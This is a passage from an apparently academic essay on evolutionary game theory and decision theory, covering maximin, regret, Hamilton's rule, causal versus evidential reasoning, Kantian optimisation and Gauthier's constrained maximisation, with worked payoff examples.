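With good beliefs, expected utility maximisers did best for every number of acts and distributions except two of each, where they always choose like agents that minimise distribution-regret. Distribution-regret generally came second. Larger belief sets now lowered fitness, because a wider range of possibilities gives an agent less guidance about the truth. With bad beliefs, the results were almost identical to those for games, and realization-regret was again competitive when there were few acts.

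Suppose there are two states and the belief set again puts the chance of the first between 0.6 and 0.8. If the true chance is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, it averages 0.7, and an agent should choose as an expected utility maximiser does. If the true chance is equally likely to be anywhere outside that range, it averages 0.45. Both 0.7 and 0.667 are then too high, but 0.667 is closer to the average.

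Beliefs about a partner are bad in this sense because each partner in the simulation settles on one act. The true distribution puts all its weight on that act, so a set of randomly drawn distributions will not include it.

Galeazzi and Galeazzi doubt that anyone could have a good reason to adopt realization-regret deliberately. It would make sense for someone who thought their own beliefs were wrong, but such a person could revise the beliefs instead. Selection could still favour realization-regret in a species that systematically misjudged its environment and could not correct its beliefs. For agents that have good beliefs but can't settle on a single distribution, their results support distribution-regret. They find no convincing evolutionary support for maximin.

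In all these results, agents never learn how their partners choose. The simulation draws a new belief set for every game, and an agent may even expect its partner to play a dominated act. In a population that met the same games for generations, agents could come to predict their partners well. Much of evolutionary game theory assumes the opposite, that agents play a Nash equilibrium.

### Maximin against equilibrium play

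Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, compare maximin players with Nash players to study people who see the world as zero-sum, with one person's gain always another's loss. Maximin is rational in two-player zero-sum games, and such people might use it everywhere. An old argument by the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman suggests that competition should eliminate them, because anyone who fails to maximise will do worse than those who do.

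Let F(M, N) be the fitness of a maximin player that meets a Nash player. Hargreaves Heap and Seven look for symmetric games that satisfy these conditions:

- (a) F(M, M) > F(N, N): maximin players do better with each other than Nash players do.
- (b) F(M, N) ≥ F(N, M): when the two types meet, the maximin player does at least as well.
- (c) F(M, M) > F(N, M): Nash players can't invade a population of maximin players.
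- (d) F(N, N) = F(M, N): a maximin player does as well against Nash players as they do against each other.

All four hold in the following game.

| Own act | Partner plays x | Partner plays y | Partner plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each. The maximin strategy is to choose y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8, which guarantees an average of at least 5.5. Two maximin players earn 6.125 each, and two Nash players earn 5.75 each. When a maximin player meets a Nash player, the maximin player earns 5.75 and the Nash player earns 5.625.

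Conditions (a) and (b) ensure that maximin players earn more on average if both types meet their own kind equally often, which Hargreaves Heap and Seven consider the cleanest comparison. With random matching, both types do so only when they are equally common. Conditions (c) and (d) are more informative about selection. If a share x of the population follows maximin, their advantage in this game is 0.5x, so they spread from any starting point, though very slowly while rare.

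But the Nash players in this example differ from the expected utility maximisers in the earlier simulations. An agent that assumes even odds would choose y, which has the highest row average. It would earn 8 with its own kind and 7.625 with a maximin player, while maximin players would earn 6.5 with it and 6.125 with each other. Even-odds agents would therefore displace maximin players in the same game where maximin does better than Nash play. The example refutes the claim that equilibrium players always outcompete others, but it gives no reason to expect maximin to displace expected utility maximisation in general.

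The example also relies on agents that can randomise. If agents had to pick a single act, a maximin player would choose y, whose worst payoff is 4, and so would a player that minimised its largest regret.

A second game from Hargreaves Heap and Seven uses only single acts. Nash players choose one act and earn 5 each when they meet each other, while maximin players choose another and earn 6 each. When a maximin player meets a Nash player, the maximin player earns 4 and the Nash player 3. Conditions (a) to (c) hold but (d) fails, so with random matching maximin spreads only once it exceeds a quarter of the population. This game also doesn't separate maximin from the other principles, because even-odds expected utility and minimax regret select the same act as maximin.

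The best reply to a maximin player in this second game is a third act, which earns 7 while the maximin player earns 8. Hargreaves Heap and Seven conclude that maximin can serve a player's interests better than always choosing the best reply. But in a population of maximin players, a newcomer that plays the third act earns 7, more than the 6 that residents earn with each other, so selection favours the newcomer's type and it spreads. Hargreaves Heap and Seven accept this but point out that it does not harm the maximin players, who earn more against newcomers than against each other.

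### How common such games are

In two-by-two games, a pair of maximin players can never both earn more than they would in every Nash equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that this is possible once one player has a third act, and that it remains possible if the payoffs change slightly. The examples therefore don't depend on exact payoffs, but they may still be uncommon.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven also counted the outcomes in all 60,480 distinct symmetric games that have three acts and payoffs ranked from 1 to 9 without ties. A third of these games have exactly one Nash equilibrium in single acts. In 72.7% of that third, maximin players behave exactly like Nash players. They do better with each other than Nash players do in 3.9%, and worse in 23.4%. Hargreaves Heap and Seven rightly conclude that neither rule is always better, but equilibrium play is better about six times as often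 as maximin.

The comparison also depends on payoffs that have no effect on how a Nash player should act. Adding an amount that depends only on the partner's act changes no best reply, and therefore no Nash equilibrium. It can change maximin choices, because a different act may then have the best worst case. Hargreaves Heap and Seven use such additions to build two versions of their first game. Nash players earn 5.25 with each other in both versions, while maximin players earn 6 with each other in one and 5 in the other. Even-odds expected utility and minimax regret select y in both versions, as they did in the original.

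Selection may favour Nash players even when everyone would be better off if all played maximin. In one economic example, two players each divide 100 units between arms and production, then share what they produce in proportion to their arms. A maximin player prepares for an opponent who puts everything into arms, and so puts in 41.4 units, because more would leave too little to share. A Nash player puts in 50. Two maximin players end up with 58.6 each, and two Nash players with 50 each. When a Nash player meets a maximin player, the Nash player gets 59.4 and the maximin player 49.2. Nash players do better whoever they meet, as defectors do in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so they take over if matching is random. Maximin players would take over instead if the index of assortativity exceeded about 0.09, well below the value of 1/4 for half-siblings.

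### What counts as a change of principle

Hargreaves Heap and Seven considered a third rule for people who see the world as zero-sum. Such a person might care about their lead over others and apply maximin to the difference between their own payoff and their partner's. Using this difference as the payoff turns any two-player game into a zero-sum game, in which maximin is already rational for an expected utility maximiser. Hargreaves Heap and Seven therefore left the rule out of their main analysis, reasoning that it changes what the player wants but not how wants lead to actions.

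They observe that minimax regret also starts by transforming the payoffs, so by their reasoning it would count as a change in preferences, as in *Smart Representations*. Broome's principle might still separate the two cases, because caring about a lead over a rival seems easier to justify than caring about a shortfall from a payoff that nobody received.

### Optimism and pessimism

Maximin is the extreme case of a pessimistic principle, and there are milder versions. Schipper (2020), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Optimism, Pessimism, and Complete Ignorance*, studies a family of rules that value an act at

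(1 − δ) × expected utility + δ × [α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case].

The weight δ measures how much the player disregards its probabilities, and α measures its optimism. If δ is 0, the player maximises expected utility. If δ is 1, the player is completely ignorant in Schipper's sense, and it follows maximin when α is 0 and maximax when α is 1. Schipper describes these attitudes as preferences, although all players value only their own payoff and differ in how they deal with uncertainty.

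Schipper finds, with some qualifications, that the attitude evolution favours depends on the type of game. Optimism with complete ignorance is stable in a class of games where doing more benefits a player less when others also do more, such as competition over output between firms. Pessimism with complete ignorance is stable in a class where doing more benefits a player more when others also do more, such as joint projects. This could help explain why people seem optimistic in some situations and pessimistic in others. He cites a finding that optimistic insurance agents sold more policies in their first year, and the many experiments in which most people avoid bets with unknown odds.

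Schipper considers small populations in which everyone plays the same game together. He calls a type stable if no single deviant can earn more than the other players. In his example, two players each demand a share of a pie and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. An extreme optimist expects its opponent to demand nothing, so it demands the whole pie. No opponent can get more than the optimist, so optimism is stable, even though two optimists always get nothing.

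In a large population whose members meet in random pairs, the same optimists would not be stable. Optimists get nothing when they meet each other, and a mutant that demands half the pie also gets nothing when it meets an optimist. But two mutants who meet get half each, so mutants have higher average fitness than optimists, however rare these meetings are.

The choice of definition makes a similar difference in a market with two firms, which Schipper uses to illustrate his class of games. A firm that produces a units while its rival produces b earns

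(100 − a − b) × a − a²/2.

If output can range from 0 to 50, an extreme optimist expects its rival to produce nothing and makes 33.3 units. An extreme pessimist expects its rival to produce 50 and makes 16.7. Their profits are as follows.

| Firm | Rival is an optimist | Rival is a pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 556 | 1,111 |
| Pessimist | 694 | 972 |

In a market with one firm of each type, the optimist earns more than the pessimist (1,111 against 694), so optimism is stable by Schipper's definition. But if firms from a large population meet in random pairs, a rare pessimist earns 694 while most optimists earn 556 against each other. A population with only these two types settles at half of each. Average output is then 25, as in the Nash equilibrium.

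Pessimism is more robust in joint projects. Suppose two partners both benefit according to the lower of their two efforts, and each loses some fitness through its own effort. A pessimist that expects no effort from its partner makes none itself, so it never does worse than its partner. In a large population of such pessimists, a hard-working mutant would lose fitness through its effort and gain nothing. Pessimism is therefore stable by either definition. Optimists, who expect full effort and provide it, are stable only in the large population, where a lone shirker gets nothing from its partners while the optimists still benefit from each other's work. In a pair, the shirker also gets nothing, but its optimistic partner loses fitness, which is enough to make optimism unstable by Schipper's definition.

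## Is cooperation due to caring preferences or to a different way of reasoning?

An animal can give up 1 unit of its own fitness to raise its sibling's fitness by 3. The sibling has the same choice, and neither knows what the other will do. An animal that values only its own fitness and considers only what its act causes won't help, because helping lowers its fitness by 1 and doesn't change what its sibling does.

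If the animal instead has a preference for its sibling's welfare, and values its sibling's fitness half as much as its own, helping is worth 3/2 − 1 = 0.5.

A different way of reasoning would also lead an animal to help its sibling, with no change in what the animal wants. Siblings often inherit the same dispositions, so an animal's act is evidence of what its sibling will do. Suppose that being helped is worth 3 units, that helping costs 1, and that the chance of the sibling helping is higher by 1/2 if the animal helps than if it doesn't. An animal that reasons from this evidence expects to receive 1.5 units more if it helps, for a net gain of 0.5.

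### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers call these two ways of reasoning causal and evidential decision theory. According to Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the evidential theory judges an option by its evidential connections to possible outcomes, and the causal theory by the agent's beliefs about its causal connections. When the act has no effect on the state, the causal value of act a is its ordinary expected utility, and its evidential value is

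Σₛ P(s | a) · u(f(s, a)),

where P(s | a) is the probability of state s given that the agent chooses a. The values are the same if the act carries no information about the state. Kment thinks that each theory gives the wrong advice in some cases. Which of them predicts what natural selection favours is a separate question from which is rational.

Skyrms (2002) argues in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* that the evidential formula is the right way to calculate fitness when individuals tend to meet others of their own type. The average fitness of helpers depends on how often they meet other helpers, which may be more often than the average member of the population does. Skyrms takes the formula from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and contrasts it with Savage's, which uses unconditional probabilities and suits random pairing.

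Let b be the benefit of help, c its cost, and r the chance that a helper's partner helps minus the chance that a non-helper's partner does. Helpers receive rb more than non-helpers on average and pay c, so they are fitter when

rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. The quantity r, called relatedness, corresponds to the index of assortativity and is again 1/2 for full siblings.

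An agent that weights its partner's payoff by r and considers only what its act causes also gains rb − c by helping, whatever its partner does. Caring, causal agents and self-interested, evidential agents therefore make the same choices for every b, c and r, and selection favours the same act. This depends on the game being additive, meaning that each act changes payoffs by the same amounts whatever the partner does.

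### When mutual help brings an extra benefit

Suppose instead that the benefit and cost are both 1, relatedness is still 1/2, and two partners who both help gain an extra 1.2 each.

| Own act | Fitness if partner helps | Fitness if partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 1.2 | −1 |
| Defect | 1 | 0 |

In a population of defectors, a caring agent expects its partner to defect. Helping would lower its own payoff by 1 and raise its partner's by 1, which it values at 0.5, so it would lose 0.5 overall. An evidential agent thinks that if it helps, its partner will help with probability 1/2, so it expects (1.2 − 1)/2 = 0.1 from helping and 0 from defecting. Completing the comparison requires the same calculations for a population of helpers.

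| Agent | Gain from helping among defectors | Gain from helping among helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, causal | −1 | 0.2 |
| Caring, causal | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| Self-interested, evidential | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, worked out what selection does in such games. They assume an infinite population of asexual organisms that interact in pairs, inherit either helping or defecting from their single parent, and have a relatedness that stays constant as the population evolves. If a share p of the population helps and mutual help brings an extra d, the fitness advantage of helpers is

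rb − c + d[r + p(1 − r)].

In the example this is 0.1 when helpers are very rare and rises to 0.7 as they take over, so helping spreads from any starting point. The evidential agent's gains are the same. A population of caring agents could keep defecting, because each prefers to defect as long as it expects its partner to defect.

Okasha and Martens then ask which utility function organisms behave as if they were maximising. They look for a function with which players who choose best replies would reach the outcomes that selection produces. Adding r times the partner's payoff to the agent's own works in additive games but fails when d is not zero. A function that Alan Grafen proposed in 1979 works in both cases. It is the utility of *homo moralis* with r as the degree of morality. In the example, an agent with this utility gains 0.1 by helping a defector and 0.7 by helping a helper.

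Even in additive games, selection does not determine a unique utility function. In these games, caring utility and Grafen's utility differ only by an amount that depends on the partner's act, so the difference does not affect an agent's best reply. Biologists can describe additive helping as concern for relatives, but an agent with no such concern could behave the same way.

### Can a utility function depend on the population?

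A version of Hamilton's rule also holds for non-additive games. It replaces b and c with statistical estimates, B and C, of how much an act changes the partner's fitness and the actor's own, averaged over the population. In the example, rB − C is 0.1 among defectors (B = 1.4, C = 0.6) and 0.7 among helpers (B = 1.8, C = 0.2). An agent that cared about its partner and used these figures would always do what selection favours.

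Okasha and Martens reject this as an account of what organisms want because B and C change as helpers become more common. They argue that if an organism's goal can change with the make-up of the population, the claim that it behaves as if pursuing a goal becomes trivial.

B and C change because they include the probability that a helper's partner also helps. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, is more willing to allow this probability in the utility function. Paternotte points out that r is defined by probabilities of the same kind, so anyone who bans this one should ban r as well. But Okasha and Martens can reply that r, unlike this probability, stays constant in their model. Allowing the probability would also make utility harder to separate from belief, since the agent's values would change whenever it revised its expectations about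 its partner.

Paternotte also proves that Grafen's utility matches selection in every symmetric game with two acts. As a counterexample with three acts, he gives a game in which full cooperation is always an equilibrium for agents with Grafen's utility, but he says its evolutionary stability depends on r. By his own formulas, though, when almost everyone cooperates fully, full cooperators have a fitness of 4 and the other types at most 3, whatever r is, so full cooperation is stable for every r. The value of r instead affects how common full cooperation must be before it can spread.

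### How much a mutation changes behaviour

The evidential agent's success in the example depends on offspring inheriting a fixed act. Suppose that they inherit a probability of helping instead. If everyone helps with probability x, a mutant with a slightly higher probability gains fitness at the rate

rb − c + d(1 + r)x

for each unit by which its probability is higher. This is exactly what a caring agent gains by helping a partner that helps with probability x. In the example it equals 1.8x − 0.5, so helping declines if x starts below about 0.28 and increases if x starts above it.

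Among defectors, a mutant that helps with probability z has a fitness advantage of 0.6z² − 0.5z, which is positive only if z exceeds 5/6. A mutant that helps occasionally bears the cost of helping but rarely meets another mutant when both help. The caring calculation therefore predicts how selection acts when mutations are small, and the evidential comparison of always helping with never helping predicts it when a mutation turns a defector into a full helper.

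The same distinction affects one of Skyrms's examples. Clones earn 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 7 and its partner 1. Since r is 1, a caring clone values the pair's total payoff. It would defect against a cooperator (for a total of 8 rather than 6) and cooperate with a defector (8 rather than 4), so caring clones settle on cooperating two thirds of the time. Skyrms thinks this must be wrong, because clones always meet their own type, so cooperators earn 3 and defectors earn 2.

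That is correct if each clone always cooperates or always defects. But if clones inherit a probability of cooperating and randomise independently, those that cooperate two thirds of the time earn 3.33 on average, more than clones with any other probability, including pure cooperators. In that case, the caring calculation gives the right answer. Grafen had found the same agreement in a Hawk-Dove game between relatives. *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games* (Bergstrom, 2000) quotes his remark that the method "amazingly happens to give the correct answer".

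Bergstrom extended the analysis to species that reproduce sexually. At first, almost all carriers of a mutant gene have only one copy, and each of their siblings has a chance r of carrying it too. If siblings share a mother and have a chance s of sharing a father, r is (1 + s)/4. Bergstrom shows that a population in which everyone plays the same strategy can resist dominant mutations, which take effect with a single copy, only if that strategy is a best reply to itself under Grafen's utility. He expresses this utility as a "semi-Kantian" maxim, which is to maximise your own fitness as if you believed that your relative would copy you with probability r. The rival maxim is to value your relative's fitness r times as much as your own.

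### What an act causes

Biologists can explain the spread of helping by counting the help that carriers of a gene receive, or by counting the help they give, weighted by relatedness. The two totals are the same on average because, as Skyrms notes, the good that one average helper does another must equal the good it gets back.

Martens (2019), in *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, argues that biologists are wrong to treat the two methods as different ways of representing the same causal process. He draws an analogy between Hamilton's inclusive fitness approach, which counts help given, and causal decision theory, and concludes that only the inclusive fitness approach separates the causes unambiguously. An animal's help causes its sibling's gain but doesn't cause the sibling to help in return. The two acts are correlated because both animals inherited the same gene.

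This is a reason to describe relatives as caring, causal agents, but it is less persuasive when payoffs are not additive. The extra 1.2 in the example arises only when both partners help, and Okasha and Martens acknowledge that in such games it is unclear which part of a payoff each act caused.

An observer might separate caring from evidential reasoning by showing an animal its sibling's choice before it makes its own. In the original game, with a benefit of 3, a caring animal still gains 0.5 by helping. An evidential animal no longer learns anything about its sibling's act from its own, so it loses 1 by helping and defects.

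Selection need not favour the caring animal here. Skyrms makes a related point about Hamilton's example of an animal that values its brother's fitness half as much as its own, because the brother has an even chance of carrying a dominant gene for cooperation. If the brother has just defected, he does not carry the gene, and helping him does not spread it. The weight of one half is right on average before the animal knows what its brother did, but wrong afterwards unless the gene affects only animals that choose second.

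### Fairness as a preference

Explanations of cooperation between people who are not related divide in a similar way. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes. In the two-player version of their model, a player's utility is

own payoff − α × (amount by which the player is behind) − β × (amount by which the player is ahead),

where α is at least as large as β and both are positive. The player still chooses a best reply, so only its preferences are unusual.

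Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. A fair-minded player that expects cooperation values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 3 − 3β, where β is how much it dislikes each point of being ahead, so it cooperates if β is above 1/3. If it expects defection, it defects too, because cooperating would earn it 0 instead of 1 and leave it behind the other player.

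Whether selection favours such a player depends on whether other players can see its preferences. If they can, fair-minded players can cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. They earn 2 with each other and 1 with fitness maximisers, who earn 1 with everyone, so fair-minded players spread. If preferences are hidden and players meet at random, fair-minded players that cooperate earn 1 less than fitness maximisers, however common they are. They can avoid this loss only by defecting too.

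Critics object that the model depends only on the final distribution of payoffs. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin added reciprocity in 2002, so that a player's concern for its partner can depend on how the partner has behaved.

### Team reasoning

Some problems of cooperation remain even when nobody has an incentive to cheat. The game that separated altruists from *homo moralis* is an example. It pays two players 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Neither altruism nor a concern for fairness gives a player any reason to expect the other to choose A.

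Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory of team reasoning to explain why A still seems the obvious choice. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". It works out which combination of acts is best for the group (here, both choosing A) and then does its part. In *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), Bacharach argued that people reason this way when they identify with a group, and that this capacity evolved because it helped groups cooperate.

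Paternotte's analysis of this game makes it possible to check when that could happen. A rare type that always chooses A in a population of B players earns 2r, while the residents earn 1, so it spreads only if relatedness exceeds 1/2. Below that level, A has to start above a share of

(1 − 2r) / [3(1 − r)],

which is 1/3 for strangers and 2/9 for half-siblings. Team reasoning is an advantage once enough others use it, but this does not explain how it became common among strangers.

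Sugden's version partly avoids the problem, because his team reasoners do their part only if they have reason to believe others will do theirs. They then need a reliable way to recognise one another, as players with visible preferences do.

The theory must also specify when people think as a group and which group they have in mind, or it can fit almost any result. It needs a measure of what is good for the group as well. In the game above, the players' interests coincide, so team reasoning doesn't change what they want. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a team reasoner has to rank outcomes in which one member gains and another loses, and that ranking looks much like a new preference.

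### Kantian optimisation

The economist John Roemer also explains cooperation without changing what people want. In his theory of Kantian optimisation, a player considering a change in its action asks whether it would gain if everyone made the same change, rather than if it alone changed.

Suppose two players contribute to a common fund. Each unit contributed gives each player 1, and contributing x costs a player x²/2. A player that takes its partner's contribution as given contributes 1, because contributing more would cost it more than it would gain. A Kantian player compares only outcomes in which both players contribute the same amount x, so it maximises 2x − x²/2 and contributes 2.

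| Fitness of | Meeting a best-reply player | Meeting a Kantian player |
|---|---|---|
| Best-reply player | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Kantian player | 1 | 2 |

With random matching, Kantian players lose to best-reply players, who earn 0.5 more whoever they meet. Kantians would displace best-reply players if the index of assortativity σ were above 1/2, but other mutants could still invade, because selection favours a contribution of 1 + σ. Full siblings (σ = 1/2) should therefore contribute 1.5, and full Kantian behaviour is stable only if players always meet their own type. Because the game is additive, agents that weight their partner's payoff by σ also contribute 1 + σ.

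Bergstrom (2009), in *Ethics, Evolution, and Games Among Family and Neighbors*, compares the Kantian rule with loving one's neighbour, which he represents as valuing both players' payoffs equally. Either can lead to better results, depending on the game. In one game, a lone defector earns 8 and its partner 0, while each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Two Kantians who can't randomise both cooperate and earn 6 in total, while two loving players take opposite actions and earn 8. In another game, a lone defector earns 5 and its partner 0, while each player earns 4 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. Loving players can get stuck defecting because a switch by one of them would reduce the total from 6 to 5, whereas Kantians cooperate and earn 8 in total.

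One objection to Kantian optimisation is that its advice depends on how we describe the acts. Two people are walking towards each other along a corridor. If both keep to their own left, they pass safely, but if both keep to the north wall, they collide. Each pair of acts is "the same" under one description and different under the other. The problem is worse when the players' situations differ, since it may be unclear what counts as a rich person and a poor person acting alike.

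Bergstrom writes the Kantian rule as a utility function whose value is the payoff a player would get if its partner acted the same way. Roemer describes the rule as a way of optimising ordinary preferences. Both versions lead to the same acts in symmetric games, so whether the rule counts as a preference or a way of reasoning again depends on whether a utility function may include payoffs from events that didn't happen.

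### An experiment on social preferences and Kantian morality

A player who shares money may do so because they dislike inequality or because they are doing what they would want everyone to do. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) reports an experiment designed to separate these motives. At Tilburg University, 136 people played six sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. Everyone specified what they would do at every decision point, both as first mover and as second mover, and then what they believed others would do. They were equally likely to be assigned either role, which made the games symmetric. The experimenters paid them for their choices in one randomly selected game and for the accuracy of their beliefs in another.

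One trust game illustrates the method. The first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or invest. After an investment, the second player can give back, so that both get R points, or keep 90 and leave the first player with 10. A first player who is certain that the second will keep the 90 points expects to get 10 from investing, whatever R is. If that player cares only about how the points are actually divided, R should not affect their decision to invest.

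The size of R matters to a person with a Kantian concern who would give back in the second role, because both players would get R if both used that person's strategy. κ is the weight the person puts on this imagined payoff. If they don't mind being behind, they invest when κ is at least 1/3 for an R of 50, but at least 1/5 for an R of 70. Someone with a κ of 1/4 would therefore start to invest when R rises from 50 to 70.

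van Leeuwen and Alger estimated κ together with α and β, the aversions to being behind and ahead. They based their main results on 112 people, after leaving out 24 with extreme estimates that suggested very noisy choices or a rule outside the model.

| Group | Share | α (behind) | β (ahead) | κ (Kantian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, treated as one type | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Two-type model, type 1 | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
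| Two-type model, type 2 | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The types differ mainly in how they feel about being ahead. Type 2 always defected in 84% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 40% for type 1. Neither type was purely selfish. A model with three types gave values of κ between 0.09 and 0.15.

The Kantian estimate, κ, was more robust than the estimates of fairness. Adding reciprocity to the model barely changed it. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that people value money logarithmically instead of linearly, the model fitted the choices better. The overall estimate of κ rose to 0.20, while β, which measures dislike of being ahead, fell from 0.24 to about zero. Some of this apparent dislike could be caution, because an equal split in an ultimatum game is also a safe choice.

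These results are good evidence that a model of fairness alone is incomplete, but they do not show that κ is part of people's preferences. A person who wants only money and thinks their partner will copy their strategy with probability κ has the same expected payoff as a Kantian with that weight. van Leeuwen and Alger argue that their model already accounts for biased beliefs because it uses the beliefs participants reported. But they asked participants only what others would do, not whether that would change if the participant chose differently. An evidential reasoner could answer accurately and still treat their own choice as evidence of what others will do.

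The two explanations differ for someone who also dislikes inequality. An evidential reasoner would consider how unequal the payoffs would be if their partner copied them, but the Kantian term in the model includes only the person's own payoff. Testing both models on the same data would be useful.

The design may also have encouraged moral choices. Van Leeuwen and Alger needed participants to be uncertain about their role to make the games symmetric, and they cite evidence that such uncertainty makes people less selfish. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) address this question directly in *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*

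Researchers have begun to look for the same motive in other species. *Kantian Morality in Non Human Primates* estimates κ from the choices of primates in several games and finds suggestive evidence that it is positive in squirrel monkeys. But a simpler heuristic fitted those data slightly better, and κ could not be identified from the other datasets.

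## Do agents keep commitments because of their preferences or their decision theory?

Cooperation often requires one party to act first and trust the other to return the favour later. By then the second party already has what it wanted, so if it cares only about its own future, it has no reason to reciprocate.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case now known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he promises the only driver nearby a reward for taking him home. He can't pay until they arrive, and he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. If he never does what he believes will be worse for him, the driver can tell that he won't pay once he is home, and leaves him in the desert.

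### Who gets out of the desert

Suppose survival is worth 100 units of fitness to the traveller and paying the reward lowers his fitness by 10. A traveller who would pay gets home and ends up with 90. One who wouldn't pay would have 100 if he got home, but the driver never stops for him, so he ends up with 0.

Parfit argues that the non-payer can't decide to pay, even though that decision would save his life. The non-payer knows that paying will be worse for him after the rescue, and that he never does such things. He therefore knows he won't pay, and according to Parfit, nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do.

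The driver doesn't have to be a perfect judge of character. Let q be the chance that he judges a traveller correctly, L the value of survival and c the cost of the reward. If he stops only for people he judges to be payers, payers average q(L − c) and non-payers average (1 − q)L. Payers do better when

q > L / (2L − c).

With a reward of 10, agents who pay have the advantage when the driver's predictions are more than about 53% accurate, which is only slightly better than chance.

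The driver also has to find the trip worthwhile. If it costs him 4 units, he will stop when the chance of getting the reward is above 40%. Suppose that drivers judge travellers correctly 90% of the time and know how many are payers. When payers are fewer than about 7% of travellers, even those who look honest are too unlikely to pay, so drivers stop for nobody. Above that share, drivers stop for those who look honest, so payers average 81 and non-payers 10, and payers spread. Once payers pass about 86%, even travellers who look dishonest are worth the trip, so drivers stop for everyone. Non-payers then earn 100 against the payers' 90 and spread in turn, so the population settles at about 86% payers.

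### Guilt as a preference

These calculations show that selection can favour travellers who pay, but not what makes them pay. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) attributed such behaviour to a change in tastes. He asked which tastes would help people who need to commit themselves to acts that will later seem unattractive. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he applied the idea to guilt and other emotions.

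If the traveller would feel guilty about breaking his promise, and counts that guilt as a loss of 15, he compares 90 from paying with 85 from keeping the money, and pays. He is still following ordinary expected utility maximisation. The guilt changes only his utility, since in this example it doesn't affect his fitness, and paying still lowers his fitness by 10.

Guilt helps the traveller only if the driver can tell that he would feel it. A blush may embarrass a liar, but Frank points out that being known to blush can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. An emotion with involuntary signs therefore both makes the traveller pay and lets the driver see that he will.

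The usual objection is mimicry, which is also a problem for visible preferences for fighting. A traveller who looks exactly like a payer but feels no guilt gets a lift 90% of the time and keeps the reward, so he averages 90 against the payers' 81. Once mimics are common enough, drivers stop picking anyone up. Frank's account works only if signs of guilt are hard to fake, or if drivers get better at spotting fakes as quickly as the fakes improve.

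### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier keeps the traveller's preferences the same but changes the principle he chooses by. A *straight maximiser* always chooses what is best for itself given what others do. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, as long as it gains from mutual cooperation, and otherwise behaves like a straight maximiser. After the rescue, a constrained maximiser would still rather have the extra 10 units, but it pays because its principle rules out taking advantage of someone who has cooperated with it.

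Sobel recounts that Gauthier rejected an argument for straight maximisation among transparent agents and argued that constrained maximisation gives them greater utility. Constrained maximisers succeed in a Prisoner's Dilemma because they cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, which is also why fair-minded players with visible preferences succeed.

Constrained maximisers need more accurate judgement when agents can partly hide their dispositions. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. A share x of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straight maximiser for its own kind, and cooperates, with probability e. On average, constrained maximisers then earn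 1 + xp − (1 − x)e and straight maximisers 1 + 2xe, so constrained maximisers do better when

p / e > (1 + x) / x.

Agents who follow Gauthier's principle must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to make a mistake if they are half the population, and more than eleven times as likely if they are a tenth. So the principle can protect cooperation that is already common much more easily than it can start cooperation among strangers.

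Parfit (2001) objects that it would be even better to appear trustworthy while being prudent, since we could then join agreements and break them whenever that benefited us. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this, because they sometimes can't conceal their intentions. This is an empirical claim whose truth depends on the species and the setting. Gauthier also has to explain how observers could recognise a constrained maximiser, since it gains nothing from its restraint if nobody can. Guilt may come with a blush, but a principle has no obvious outward sign.

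A separate dispute is whether it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility one can attain in practice, and that once one has it, it is rational to act on it. Parfit denies that the second claim follows from the first. In his counterexample, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane and tells the robber to go ahead. Taking the drug was rational because threats no longer work on him, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

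Parfit's objection is strong against the claim that keeping a disadvantageous promise is rational. It weakens an evolutionary explanation only slightly, because that explanation needs only the first step. Selection favours a disposition that brings more fitness over a lifetime, whether or not each resulting act is rational.

### Parental care as a commitment

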